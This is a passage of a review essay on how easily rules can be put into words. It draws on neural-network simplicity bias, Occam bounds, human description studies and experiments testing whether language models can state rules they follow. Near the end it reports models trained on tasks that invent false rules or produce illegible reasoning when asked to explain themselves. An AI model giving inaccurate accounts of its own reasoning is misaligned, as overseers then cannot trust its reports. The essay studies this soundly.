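A preference for simple rules doesn't extend to every rule that is simple to state. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) notes that random networks are unlikely to generate some simple functions, because their outputs tend to stay the same when a large part of the input changes. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for transformers on two very short rules about strings of zeros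 and ones, "an even number of ones" and "the first digit is one".

Kövér and colleagues base their argument on sensitivity, the number of digits in a string that would each reverse the label if changed alone. Every digit does this under the rule "an even number of ones", and only the first digit does under "the first digit is one", so no string has a sensitivity of zero under either rule. They prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function that gives many strings a sensitivity of zero, once the inputs are long enough. The weights that compute either rule at every length therefore take up none of the volume of possible weights. Under "more ones than zeros", most strings have a sensitivity of zero because they are far from a tie, and transformers learned this rule reliably in their experiments.

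The proof concerns random weights and arbitrarily long inputs, so networks may still learn these rules on short strings. GPT-3, for instance, learned "starts with the word *W*", which closely resembles "the first digit is one", on strings of five words. But the proof shows that a short description doesn't guarantee that a rule will be easy for a network to learn.

Untrained networks also favour rules that give nearly all inputs the same label, according to *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019). Such rules are easy to describe, for example as "false" or "false except for these two". Tasks with equal numbers of true and false inputs exclude these rules, so a weighted fraction based on random networks could be too high for those tasks.

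These studies all measure simplicity formally, by compression, sensitivity or formula length. To estimate the weighted fraction for English, an experimenter could train a network many times from different random weights, record the labels it gives to every input, and look for a short description of each table of labels. Mingard and colleagues did the first part with 1,000 training runs for each of three rules. Their networks with the stronger preference for simple rules most often learned a rule simpler than the true one. A description of the true rule would then be longer than the learned rule needs.

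### Estimating the fraction for a rule generator

Researchers who build synthetic classification tasks usually take their rules from a program that combines conditions at random. The reachable fraction of that program's rules is a practical thing to measure, and takes four steps:

1. Sample several hundred rules from the generator.
2. Remove duplicates by meaning. Two rules are duplicates if they give the same labels to every input, or to a large shared sample when there are too many inputs to check. Wang and colleagues removed near-duplicates as well.
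3. Search for a description of each remaining rule within the budget, using the same reader, tolerance and amount of effort for all of them.
4. Report the share of rules for which the search succeeded, with a confidence interval.

If the search succeeds for 150 of 200 rules, the estimated fraction is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 69% to 80%. If it succeeds for none of the 200, the fraction could be as high as 1.5%. Sampling can't detect a fraction as small as 2⁻⁴², so for very large sets of rules the counting bound is more informative than an experiment.

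The interval accounts only for sampling error. The search can also miss short descriptions, so the success rate tends to be too low. One check is to write 50 descriptions within the budget, turn each into a program, and give the programs to writers who haven't seen the descriptions. If they find adequate descriptions for only 45, the search is probably missing at least a tenth of the reachable rules. It may be missing more, because rules that began as English sentences are likely to be easier to describe than rules from the generator.

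Removing duplicates also changes what the experiment estimates. Suppose a generator produces "red" a third of the time, in forms such as "red and (large or small)". Keeping the duplicates gives the fraction of rules with short descriptions, weighted by the generator's probabilities, which is the right fraction for predicting how many tasks in a dataset have short descriptions. Removing them counts "red" once, but the sample still isn't uniform over the distinct rules, because rules the generator produces often are more likely to appear at least once. For a small set, such as the 256 rules on three features, testing every rule is easier.

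### How many examples a description is worth

The scarcity of short descriptions is also why a short description that fits many examples is probably close to correct. Learning theorists call the formal version an Occam bound. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, state it for a learner that picks the shortest description consistent with *n* random labelled examples. If that description has *k* bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

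error ≤ (*k* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *n*,

where the error is the share of new inputs, drawn from the same distribution, that the description labels wrongly.

A rule that mislabels a share *e* of inputs fits *n* random examples with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−*en*). Because there are few short descriptions, a bad rule among them is unlikely to fit by luck. This is more likely among the many long descriptions, so they need more examples. The proof requires that 2⁻ᵏ, where *k* is a rule's description length in bits, add up to at most 1 over all rules. Code lengths under a language model meet this condition because they come from probabilities.

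For a description of 100 bits and δ = 0.05, the numerator of the bound is 69.3 + 3.0 = 72.3, so guaranteeing an error of at most 5% takes 1,447 examples. With 32 examples, the bound is 2.26, which is uninformative because no error can exceed 1. For the bound to fall below 50% with 32 examples, the description can have at most 18 bits, which isn't enough to pick out "design" and "save".

With enough data, English descriptions can give useful guarantees. Arora and Zhang described how to train ResNet-152, an image classifier, in a mixture of English, equations and diagrams. The description took 1,032 bits, at 10 bits per English word. The classifier's measured error was 4.49% on 50,000 test images, and a related bound limits its true error to no more than 9.49%, with 95% confidence. For a reader who already knows AlexNet, an earlier classifier, the description takes 556 bits and the limit falls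 to 7.89%.

The same reasoning applies to prompts. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) used a language model's probabilities to bound the error of prompts for image classifiers. The prompts with the best guarantees fitted the training data and had high probability under the language model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) looked for useful bounds from fewer examples by starting from more informative probabilities, which researchers can choose using separate data.

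A learner with low error may not have found the true rule. Yang and colleagues point out that two rules can both fit the training data and have similar guarantees, yet disagree on inputs outside the training distribution.

Thirty-two labels alone can't identify most rules. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, ways to label 32 inputs, so 32 labels can separate at most that many hypotheses. On ten features, 2⁹⁹² rules fit any given labels for 32 different inputs. For every other input, exactly half of these rules give true and half give false, so the examples give no reason to prefer either label unless the learner already considers some rules more likely than others.

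People and models evidently rely on prior expectations about which rules are likely. The 16 strings that a person needed for Sherburn and colleagues' rules can separate at most 65,536 hypotheses, but a vocabulary of a thousand words allows almost half a million rules of the form "contains *A* or *B*". Knowing that the pattern was simple must have helped the person exclude many of the alternatives. Ellis's system also learned more accurately with a prior fitted to people's judgements.

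Giving every rule the same 32 examples therefore makes rules with long descriptions harder to learn, apart from any difficulty in stating them. If the model gives a shorter rule that also fits the examples, it may have failed to learn the intended rule, and description length would predict that mistake even if the model could put every rule it had learned into words. The dataset from Sherburn and colleagues also includes lists of 64 and 128 examples. Using these longer lists for harder rules, until the model labels new strings equally well under every rule, would make failure to learn a less likely explanation.

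## What people's descriptions show about length and verbalizability

Asking people to describe something once and counting their words is far easier than measuring a rule's effective description length, which takes many drafts and many test inputs. Sun and Firestone used this simpler method with pictures in *Seeing and Speaking* (2021), and found that word counts rose with complexity up to a point and then fell.

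### Spoken descriptions of simple and complex pictures

In the first experiment, people recruited online described smoothed shapes with 3 to 34 sides. The researchers measured each shape's complexity from its skeleton, a branching line through the middle of the shape, by adding up how much the branches turn. Each participant described 20 shapes from across the range. The researchers suggested saying enough for someone else to draw the shape.

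The second experiment used six-by-six grids of dots in six shades of blue. In the most orderly grids, every row or every column had a single shade. The researchers made the others by mixing in dots from a shuffled grid, at levels from 10% to 100%. In the third experiment, a red disk moved around the screen for about three seconds and changed direction between 1 and 20 times. Participants saw the motion once and then described it.

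Software transcribed the recordings, and in a pilot test its word counts differed from a researcher's by 4.7% on average. The three experiments produced 11,054 usable clips.

| | Shapes | Dot grids | Motion paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 160 | 140 | 120 |
| Participants | 251 | 314 | 303 |
| Clips analysed | 3,818 | 3,991 | 3,245 |
| Average words per description | 41 | 35 | 22 |
| Variance in length explained by a straight line | 29% | 51% | 7% |
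| Variance explained by a rise-and-fall curve | 41% | 56% | 17% |
| Correlation between complexity and words for randomness | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

In all three experiments, items of moderate complexity got the longest descriptions. A participant could describe a simple shape as "almost a perfect square with one corner chopped off", but needed more words as the shapes gained parts. The most irregular shapes got shorter descriptions again.

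A curve of this kind can also fit data that only level off. Sun and Firestone therefore fitted two straight lines, one for the simpler items and one for the more complex items, although they had not designed the experiments for this test. The line for complex items sloped downwards in all three experiments, though only just significantly for the shapes. The line for simple items rose clearly for shapes and dot grids, but its rise was not significant for motion paths. The rising line for dot grids covered only 40 of the 140 items, so the dot-grid pattern is mostly a decline.

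To explain the decline, the researchers counted how often people used the words "random", "irregular", "odd", "disorganized", "crazy", "strange" and "weird". These words became more common as the items became more complex. Calling a grid random describes the kind of grid it is but leaves out where the dots are. Sun and Firestone compare this to lossy compression, which saves space by discarding detail. In their analogy, a programmer who has to reproduce a patternless string of zeros and ones can either copy out the whole string or write a short program that picks digits at random. The short program produces a similar string but almost never the same one.

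People might also have given up on the hardest items. The researchers accept that this may be part of the explanation, but argue that it cannot be all of it, because participants said that the items lacked a pattern and did not only stop early. The two explanations are hard to separate, since people who give up might naturally say "it's just random" too, but either one would make word counts misleading.

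Sun and Firestone point out that the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky made a partly opposite prediction in 1972, that random-looking sequences would have the longest verbal descriptions. That prediction is right about the shortest *adequate* description. Naming the shade of every dot in a grid takes 36 words, and most shuffled grids have no pattern that allows a much shorter list. But the average description in the experiment had 35 words, and people described the shuffled grids more briefly than the moderately ordered ones, so they can't have been specifying every dot.

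The length of a spontaneous description therefore measures verbalizability only if a reader can recover the item from the description. The word counts in these experiments don't depend on whether a listener could draw the shape or pick out the grid. That is reasonable for comparing how people represent simple and complex things, but it would be a serious mistake when measuring how verbalizable a rule is. "There's no clear pattern" is four words long, no longer than any of the clipped descriptions of Types II to VI, but a reader can't use it to label anything. If an experimenter averaged the lengths of the descriptions a model or person wrote for each rule, the least verbalizable rules could have some of the shortest averages.

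Some notations are meant to prevent this kind of loss. Knitters, for example, write patterns in abbreviations that let another knitter reproduce the fabric. Sun and Firestone suggest testing whether descriptions of very complex items would still get shorter in such a code. If every description had to be good enough to reproduce the item, descriptions should keep getting longer as the items get more complex.

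### Long descriptions that say little

A long description can be as uninformative as a short one. Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, separated length from specificity, which they define as how well a description picks out its target from a set of alternatives. They gathered four descriptions for each of 5,000 photographs from MS COCO, a collection in which people wrote five captions for each picture.

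To measure specificity, they used CLIP, the previously mentioned model for comparing images and text, as the reader. CLIP scored how well a description fitted each of the 5,000 photographs, and the researchers recorded the right photograph's rank. A rank of 1 means that CLIP scored the right photograph highest.

| Description | Content | Average rank of the right photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Original | one caption written by a person | 26.8 |
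| Verbose | the same content in more words | 34.2 |
| Composite | details from all five captions | 12.2 |
| Image-to-text | written by GPT-4o-mini from the photograph | 7.9 |

One original caption reads "There are three girls playing a video game together." The verbose version uses the phrases "a total of three girls" and "engaged in the activity", which add words but don't rule out any more photographs. The composite version adds that the girls are young, sitting next to each other, and using a Nintendo Wii with wheels.

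The verbose descriptions did slightly worse than the shorter originals. Kapur and colleagues think that CLIP may have been trained on the original captions, which would give them an advantage. That can't explain why the composite descriptions did better than both the original and verbose ones. After allowing for length, the correct photographs ranked about 21 places higher with composite descriptions than with verbose ones. Thirty people comparing pairs of descriptions also preferred the composite version to a verbose one of the same length.

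Longer captions were more specific only when people had written them. Length made no reliable difference to the specificity of the verbose and image-to-text descriptions, and longer composite descriptions were very slightly less specific. So even if length tracks content in people's descriptions, researchers can't assume that it does in a model's.

How a writer shortens a description also affects how specific it is. GPT-4o-mini's descriptions became slightly more specific when the prompt asked it to be as concise as possible. When the prompt set a limit of 200 characters, the right photograph ranked about 10 places lower than with the concise descriptions, even at matched lengths. Kapur and colleagues suggest that a fixed limit leads to arbitrary cuts, while a request for concision leaves the model free to select what to keep. These effects are small. The measure varies a lot from photograph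 to photograph, and the type of instruction explains only about 1% of the variance. Still, they are a reason to ask for concision when collecting first drafts of rule descriptions and to apply any word limit afterwards.

The same idea works for rules if the alternatives are other rules. Suppose the reader knows that the rule is one of the 70 that split the eight objects into four and four. "Red, with one exception each way" has six words and leaves 16 possibilities, because any one of the four red objects could be false and any one of the four blue objects could be true. "Red, but blue if small and round" has seven words and leaves only one possibility. A reader who is given the first description and labels by colour gets 75% of the objects right, while a reader who follows the second gets them all right.

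A description also needs more detail when there are more alternatives to distinguish. When Kapur and colleagues compared each photograph with only three others, the average rank was between 1.00 and 1.02 for every type of description, so even the verbose ones nearly always identified the right photograph. Similarly, a vague description of a rule can pass a test that includes only a few obviously different rules.

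Adding detail helps only if the detail is true. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini change one detail in each of 37 composite captions they had checked, so that it no longer fitted the original. The average rank of the right photograph worsened from about 17 to 31. However, CLIP has known difficulties with spatial relationships, so it could miss some errors that a person would notice.

### Agreement between speakers

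Codability is an older measure from psychology of how easily people can put something into words. Brown and Lenneberg (1954), in *A study in language and cognition*, used it to test whether people recognise colours better when their language codes those colours well. *Not All Flavor Expertise Is Equal*, a study of how wine and coffee experts describe smells and flavours, lists four criteria for codability: people describe the thing concisely, consistently, correctly and with dedicated terms. Conciseness is only one of these, and the study measures it in characters.

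Consistency has become a standard measure by itself. According to *Culture shapes how we describe facial expressions*, Brown and Lenneberg found that several measures of codability were correlated and that agreement between speakers captured the idea best. Researchers now often calculate agreement as

Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1),

where *N* is the number of answers, *n* is the number of people who gave a particular answer, and the sum runs over all the different answers. This is the probability that two people picked at random gave the same one. If seven people out of ten call a colour "red", two say "crimson" and one says "scarlet", the score is (42 + 2 + 0) / 90, or 0.49. It would be 1 if all ten agreed and 0 if all ten answers were different.

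An experimenter can measure agreement between speakers without a reader or the right answer, and without rewarding brevity. But speakers can agree on a description that fits many things, or on one that is wrong. Most people might call a Type V rule "the red ones", which would score well for agreement but mislabel two of the eight objects.

Lucy and Shweder, in *Whorf and His Critics* (1979), compared how much people agree on the wording of a description with how well a reader can use it. They wanted to know why people remember some colours better than others, and used 24 target colours from a larger array of chips. In one experiment, 29 students described each target in at most three words, so that another person could find it among other colours. The researchers combined the most common wordings into a basic description of each colour. Ten other students then picked the chip that best fitted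 each description.

The readers picked the right chip 34% of the time. Other people tended to remember a colour better if readers had picked its chip correctly more often, with a correlation of 0.59 after a short interval and 0.63 after a longer one. Agreement between the describers did not correlate significantly with memory at either interval (−0.20 and −0.12).

These figures are imprecise because they come from only 24 colours. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.80 for the correlation of 0.59, and −0.56 to 0.22 for the correlation of −0.20. But another experiment supports the result for readers. Lucy and Shweder had 22 pairs of people sit on opposite sides of a table with the array between them. One person described a chip and the other had up to five attempts to find it. The second person found it on the first attempt 40% of the time, and the correlations between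 their success and memory were between 0.54 and 0.58.

The reason may be that some descriptions fit many chips. Lucy and Shweder give the example of "light green", which may apply to more of the chips than "dark orange". Even if everyone agrees that a chip is light green, that description doesn't help a reader choose among several light greens. When the readers marked every chip that a description could reasonably apply to, they marked between 1.2 and 4.2 chips on average, depending on the target. Colours whose descriptions fit fewer chips were easier to remember.

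Things that people can communicate accurately in few words are not always easier to remember. Agrillo and Roberson (2009), in *Colour language and colour cognition*, compared the best examples of eight basic colour words, such as a typical red, with less typical shades. People communicated the typical colours faster, more accurately and in fewer words, whatever other colours surrounded them. But when the surrounding colours were in random order, people recognised the typical colours no better than the others.

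For rules, this favours the reader's accuracy over agreement between writers. Agreement is still worth checking, because if ten writers who know the true rule produce ten quite different descriptions, the search for a short one probably isn't finished.

### Categories that people can learn but struggle to describe

Unlike a description of a single colour or photograph, a rule has to sort many items. Psychologists who study how people learn categories call some rules "verbalizable", and usually decide by judgement which ones qualify. *A Neuropsychological Theory of Multiple Systems in Category Learning* (Ashby, Alfonso-Reese and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes rule-based categories, which people can separate with an easily stated rule, from information-integration categories, which require people to combine two or more dimensions before making any decision.

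Lines that vary in length and tilt can illustrate both rule-based and information-integration tasks. Suppose lengths run from 10 to 90 millimetres and tilts from 10 to 90 degrees. The rule-based task puts lines longer than 50 millimetres in category A. The information-integration task puts a line in A if its length in millimetres exceeds its tilt in degrees.

| Line | Rule-based | Information-integration |
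|---|---|---|
| 60 mm, 20° | A | A |
| 60 mm, 80° | A | B |
| 40 mm, 20° | B | A |
| 40 mm, 80° | B | B |

In the rule-based task, a learner can ignore tilt and ask whether the line is long. In the other task, both long lines and steep lines can belong to either category. Researchers count the rule "long and steep" as rule-based even though it uses both dimensions, because a person can judge length and tilt separately and then combine the two answers. Comparing length with tilt directly is much harder because they have no natural common scale.

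The information-integration rule has a seven-word statement, "length in millimetres exceeds tilt in degrees". A reader with a ruler and a protractor could apply it perfectly, but it is of little use to a participant who sees each line briefly and can't measure anything. Verbalizability therefore depends on the reader, as in the definition of effective description length. "Long lines" is a good short approximation, which labels 75% of the lines correctly if all lengths and tilts are equally likely and independent.

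Ashby and colleagues propose that people learn the two kinds of category with different systems. An explicit system tries out rules that the learner could state, keeps the current rule in working memory, and replaces it when it leads to mistakes. A procedural system gradually associates groups of similar stimuli with responses, much as people acquire a motor skill. It depends on a reward signal in the brain that must arrive soon after the response. If this is right, people could label stimuli accurately in an information-integration task without having a rule to report.

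The theory predicts that delaying feedback will harm only the procedural system. Maddox, Ashby and Bohil (2003), in *Delayed Feedback Effects on Rule-Based and Information-Integration Category Learning*, gave participants feedback on each answer either immediately or after 2.5, 5 or 10 seconds. Even a 10-second delay did not affect accuracy in the rule-based task, but a 2.5-second delay lowered it in the information-integration task. The researchers also fitted models of different strategies to each participant's answers and found that, with delayed feedback, more people in the information-integration task responded as if they were using simple rules.

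### Two systems or one scale of difficulty

This experiment compares a rule on one dimension with a rule on two, so the information-integration task may be more sensitive to delay because it is more complex. Nosofsky, Stanton and Zaki (2005) raised this objection to a related result in *Procedural Interference in Perceptual Classification*. Earlier research had found that swapping the response buttons after training harmed performance on information-integration categories but not on rule-based ones, which suggested that people had learned the information-integration categories partly as movements. Nosofsky and colleagues found that swapping the buttons also harmed performance on rule-based categories when the rule was more complex.

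Newell, Dunn and Kalish (2011), in *Systems of Category Learning: Fact or Fantasy?*, reviewed many such differences and argued that explaining them doesn't require two systems. One of their methods is to plot accuracy on one kind of task against accuracy on the other, with a point for each experimental condition. If all the points lie on a single rising curve, one underlying quantity, such as how much a person has learned, is enough to explain them. Where the curve is nearly flat or nearly vertical, a change in that quantity could greatly affect accuracy on one task and barely affect it on the other.

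Maddox and Ing partly answered the complexity objection in *Delayed Feedback Disrupts the Procedural-Learning System but Not the Hypothesis-Testing System in Perceptual Category Learning* (2005). They used rule-based categories that depended on two dimensions, as the information-integration categories did. Delayed feedback again harmed only information-integration learning, so the number of relevant dimensions can't explain the difference, although other kinds of complexity might.

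The result depended on what people saw during the delay before feedback. Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012), in *The effect of feedback delay and feedback type on perceptual category learning*, first reproduced it by showing a picture that resembled the stimuli. When they showed a less similar, fixed pattern instead, the difference between the two kinds of category disappeared. This is hard to explain with the simple form of the two-systems theory, because the reward signal arrives equally late whichever image people see. The picture may have interfered with people's memory of the stimulus, which would matter more when they needed its exact length and tilt.

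The experiments on delay don't establish that people learn verbalizable and unverbalizable categories with separate systems, and they can't rule out that words play a role. In these tasks, rules that are hard to put into words tend to be more complex in other ways too, and the same problem affects tests of language models. To measure verbalizability separately, an experimenter could give new participants a written rule without examples and record how well they label the stimuli by eye. It would then be useful to compare rules that people learn equally fast from examples but don't find equally easy to apply from a description.

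### Rules that people state after learning them

In two of the original studies of the six category types, the order of difficulty from Type I to Type VI was the same for participants' statements of the rules as for their learning. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird argue that the difficulty comes from the number of separate possibilities a person has to keep in mind after dropping irrelevant features. The Type II rule in the first table has two possibilities: large and red, or small and blue. A Type IV rule such as "at least two of red, large and square" has three: red and large, red and square, or large and square.

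The count for Types I to VI is 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4. It gives Types II and III the same value although people find Type III harder, a problem it shares with the true minimum formula length. But it may be closer to how people word rules they have just worked out. A person's own statement of a rule can be much longer than the shortest adequate one. For Type IV, someone might say "red and large or red and square or large and square", which is correct but takes eleven words, while "majority of red, large, square" takes five. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird conclude that no existing theory fully explains how people simplify the concepts they form.

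Bramley and Xu (2023), in *Active inductive inference in children and adults*, collected such statements from 54 children, aged about nine on average, and 50 adults. Participants arranged coloured blocks of different sizes and tested whether each arrangement produced an effect. A hidden rule, such as "there is a red block", determined which arrangements did. Participants then guessed the rule in their own words.

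The children and adults investigated the same rules, but the children's guesses were substantially more complex, and the children found the simple true rules less reliably. The length of a person's statement therefore depends on the person as well as the rule, and measuring the rules by the children's statements would give higher values than measuring them by the adults'.

Someone can state an overcomplicated rule and still label arrangements fairly accurately. If the true rule is "there is a red block" and they guess "there is a small red block", their guess gives the wrong label only when there are red blocks but none are small. The experimenter has to include such arrangements to find out whether the person was using the extra condition.

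People can convey most of what they have learned about a category by describing it, since the students in Chopra and colleagues' experiment labelled almost as accurately as their teachers. But average accuracy can be high even when readers can't use some of the descriptions, like the ambiguous definitions of "wudsy" that Piantadosi and colleagues collected.

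## How well language models state the rules they follow

The ArticulateRules experiments come close to directly testing whether a language model can state a rule it applies. Sherburn and colleagues wrote 29 templates, such as "contains the word *W* and a digit", and a program turned each one into many rules by filling in the words. The templates range from 3 words ("contains a digit") to 13 ("starts with the word *W* or repeats the word *V* but not both"). If a short description were enough for a model to state a rule, a model should be able to state almost any of these rules once it labels the strings well.

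### One-line rules that models could not state

Sherburn and colleagues used altered strings, which settle details that ordinary strings leave open, such as whether "DOG" counts under the rule "contains the word 'dog'". They altered strings in 15 ways, including inserting spaces into a word, adding Markdown formatting, and replacing the string with an instruction to label it true. Under the rule "contains 'card'", strings with "cardinal" or "carte" are false. When models had to learn a rule from the prompt alone, half of the 64 examples were altered, and the test strings included kinds of alteration that the examples didn't.

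These strings also make the exact description longer. A reader given only "contains 'card'" can't tell whether "CARD" counts, so an adequate description would be closer to "contains 'card' as a separate lower-case word". Sherburn and colleagues accepted the simpler version from the models.

For each model, the researchers picked the three templates with which it labelled ordinary strings best. Then they tested it on altered strings, asked it to choose between a true and a false statement of the rule, and asked it to state the rule in its own words. Curie, Babbage and Ada are smaller versions of GPT-3.

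| Model | Correct labels, ordinary strings | Correct labels, altered strings | Correct choice of two statements | Correct statement in own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |
| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| Curie | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |
| Babbage | 92% | 73% | 51% | 0% |
| Ada | 96% | 82% | 51% | 0% |

All five models labelled ordinary strings well, but only GPT-4 could usually state the rule. It was right every time for one template and averaged about 58% on the other two. The best three templates could differ between models, so the rows don't compare models on the same rules. Three templates per model are also too few to show whether rules with longer descriptions are harder to state.

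The researchers would also have accepted a different rule if it described the model's labels over a wide range of strings, but they found no statement of such a rule. The examples in the prompt contradicted the rule in every wrong statement they reviewed.

The researchers trained GPT-3 on 300 labelled problems and then on 500 with altered strings to get it to follow more of the rules. It then labelled more than 90% of both kinds of string correctly for ten templates, but never gave a correct answer across 200 requests to state the rule.

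Next, they trained it on correct statements for nine of the ten templates, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this for each template. Seven templates stayed at 0%. "Contains the word *W* and the word *V* in sorted order" reached 40%, "contains the word *W* and a digit" reached 15%, and "contains the word *W*" reached 5%. Among these three, longer descriptions scored higher, the opposite of what we would expect if rules with shorter descriptions were easier to state, but each template had few trials. The 5% is also no higher than the error rate of the judge, GPT-4, which agreed with a person on about 95% of statements.

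The trained model often stated a wrong rule that included the right word. For "ends with 'sharp'", it wrote that the input contains "sharp" and a noun. It also did badly at choosing between two statements. Before it was trained on statements, it chose the true one only 8% of the time for "does not start with the word *W*", where guessing gives 50%. Something other than the rule must have influenced its choices. Sherburn and colleagues warn that a model could also do well on this test without knowing the rule, by picking the option that most resembles the inputs.

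It's also uncertain how closely the trained GPT-3 followed the intended rules. When the researchers left one kind of alteration out of the training, accuracy on that kind was above 90% for all ten templates if it was inserted instructions, but for only six if it was inserted spaces and three if it was Markdown. The intended rule therefore describes the model's behaviour on unfamiliar strings imperfectly, but this doesn't explain why the model's statements contradicted the examples it was given.

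Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have tried hard enough, and that ten templates gave the model little variety to learn from. They finished most of the work by June 2023, and there doesn't appear to be a published rerun on newer models, so the 72% figure is a poor guide to what current models can do. GPT-3's results on the ten templates still show that a model can fail to state a rule even when the rule has a short description.

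### Accurate statements of inexact rules

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, GPT-4 also had to state rules about coloured shapes. The 112 rules came from the "wudsy" experiment. For 34 of them, an object's label depends only on its own colour, shape and size, as in "circle or blue". For the other 78, it can depend on other objects in the set, as in "same color as another object". After each set of labelled objects, GPT-4 stated the rule and then labelled the next set. The researchers turned its statements into short programs and checked the programs against the labels. For two of the measures in the table, they sampled 16 of the 78 rules.

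| | Rules about single objects | Rules about the set |
|---|---|---|
| Late labels correct, without stating a rule | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Late labels correct, after stating a rule | 93.4% | 68.7% |
| Labels that agree with the stated rule | 96.3% | 95.5% (sample) |
| Earlier labels that the stated rule fits | 90.1% | 76.6% (sample) |
| Final statement equivalent to the true rule | 44.1% | 0% |

"Late" labels are those for the last quarter of the objects. GPT-4 nearly always labelled objects as its stated rule required, but fewer than half of its final statements were equivalent to the true rule, even for single objects. Equivalence is a strict test. When the rule was "blue or green", GPT-4's statement "green, or a blue triangle or rectangle" fit 95% of the labels but failed because it left out blue circles.

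Some correct statements were much longer than necessary. For example, "circle or blue" became "blue or (yellow or green circle)", which has twice as many words. GPT-4 tended to cover new examples by adding features to its statement. For rules about the set, this produced long lists of colours, shapes and sizes. None of its final statements for those rules mentioned other objects in the set, and only 4.4% of all its statements in the sample did.

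GPT-4 also stated some rules much more accurately than others of similar length. It got "small and blue" exactly right, but its statement for "blue or small" fitted only 70% of the labels. It did worst on the three rules with "exclusive or", even though one of them, "circle xor blue", has only three words. Its statements for these rules fitted between 53% and 74% of the labels.

The researchers think the simplest explanation for the agreement between statements and labels is that both come from the same internal representation of the rule. But GPT-4 wrote its statement first and could read it while labelling. A person who wrote down a rule and then followed it would also show high agreement, even if they would otherwise have used a different rule. GPT-4 also labelled more accurately when it didn't have to state a rule. It may have been using something better than the rule it could write down,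 or the longer instructions for stating a rule may have reduced its accuracy.

GPT-4 may also have treated each object's label as independent of the other objects. The researchers suggest that it might have used words such as "every" and "some" more often if the prompt had listed them. Its failure to state rules that involve other objects could then be due partly to how it interpreted the task.

### Stating a rule and acting on it

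Newer models have the same difficulty in a text adventure. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) built Hero's Journey, a set of tasks in which a model must read accounts of earlier quests, work out a hidden rule, and act on it in a new quest. For example, a guardian's class may determine the size of the weapon that defeats it, while its role determines the weapon's colour. A "ranger" who is also a "berserker" then requires a colossal grey weapon.

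The rule determines which item to get in four of the eight tasks, and which extra steps to take and when in the other four. The accounts always contain enough information to work out the rule, along with some irrelevant quests.

A model could succeed by trying every option, so the researchers gave more credit for needing fewer attempts. If trying everything would take *n* attempts and the model succeeds on attempt *t*, its efficiency is

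(*n*/*t* − 1) / (*n* − 1).

The action score is efficiency multiplied by the share of quests completed. With nine options, efficiency is 1 for success on the first attempt, 0.25 on the third and 0 on the ninth. For the statement score, the model reads the same accounts and describes the rule. Another model grades the description 0, 1 or 2, and its grades agreed with those of two people about as well as the two people agreed with each other.

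Across six models and eight tasks, the action and statement scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.54. The correlation was 0.72 for the tasks about items and 0.36 for the tasks about steps, though the second figure could easily be due to chance. For people it was 0.85, but only seven took part, and Zheng and colleagues call the human results indicative. On average, people beat the strongest model by 13% on the action score and 30% on the statement score.

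The 0.54 doesn't show that being able to state a rule helps a model act on it. Stronger models may do both better, and easier tasks may raise both scores, even if neither ability affects the other. The 48 points also come from only six models, so they aren't independent.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers varied how much the accounts revealed about the rule. With GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, action scores on half the tasks rose until the accounts contained just enough to identify the rule, then levelled off when the researchers doubled the number of accounts. A model that benefited only from more text would probably have kept improving.

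In other cases, models acted well but could not state the rule. Some, most clearly Gemini-3.1-Flash, had statement scores near zero but higher action scores than people whose statements were equally poor. Copying options from the accounts could explain part of this. If the accounts mention four weapons and one is right, picking one of the four at random succeeds a quarter of the time. In one task, action scores followed the success rate expected from such guessing more closely than they followed the amount of information about the rule.

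A model can also work out the rule and then fail to carry out the steps. GPT-5.4-mini scored higher when it could name the right item or procedure directly, by 0.10 on the tasks about items and 0.27 on the tasks about steps. A low action score is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't found the rule. The statement score compares the model's statement with the true rule, so a model gets no credit for accurately describing a wrong rule it is following.

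### Rules that models learn through training

In these experiments the examples were in the prompt when the model had to state the rule. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* (2026) tested whether models can state what they have learned through changes to their weights. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, two fairly small open models, to answer immediately, without writing any reasoning first. The four tasks were:

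- **Sorting.** The model puts four to eight numbers in increasing order.
- **Table lookup.** One table pairs Greek letters with numbers, and another pairs numbers with colours. Given two letters, the model has to find their numbers, subtract the smaller from the larger, and give the colour for the result. The instructions never mention subtraction.
- **A grid game.** Two pieces move one square at a time on a four-by-four board. A piece can capture the other only from a "hot" square, where the row and column numbers add up to an even number.
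- **Chess puzzles.** The model gives the first move of the solution.

The tables changed with every example, so the model couldn't memorize the answers. It had to subtract to solve the task in general, so the researchers can look for that step in its explanation.

As the models got better at the grid game and chess, their explanations didn't improve to match. They often made up rules for the grid game, such as one about the square between the two pieces being hot. Sorting was the only task whose rule they could state, and even then they sometimes claimed to sort by text length and then alphabetically.

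All these rules except chess are easy to put into English. "Look up both letters, subtract the smaller number, look up the result" has twelve words. If a model performs the lookup but can't mention subtraction, it's probably not because the rule is hard to put into words.

The researchers also let both models reason in writing before each move in the grid game and rewarded them for good moves. Both learned to play, but their reasoning about the rules was incoherent or illegible, and neither could state the rules afterwards. Llama gave incorrect rules, while gpt-oss-20b still said it didn't know them. The researchers had expected this training to produce readable reasoning. One commenter found the result less surprising, because only the moves earned rewards and writing "I know the rules" wouldn't have improved the moves.

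The training had side effects that make these failures harder to interpret. The models learned the tasks narrowly and often did worse on slight variations, such as inserting a number into a sorted list. After the long training on chess, they became worse at explaining anything about chess. The training data included ordinary questions and answers to prevent this, and without them the models completely lost the ability to explain their moves. For chess, at least, the failure may be a general loss of ability to talk about the subject.

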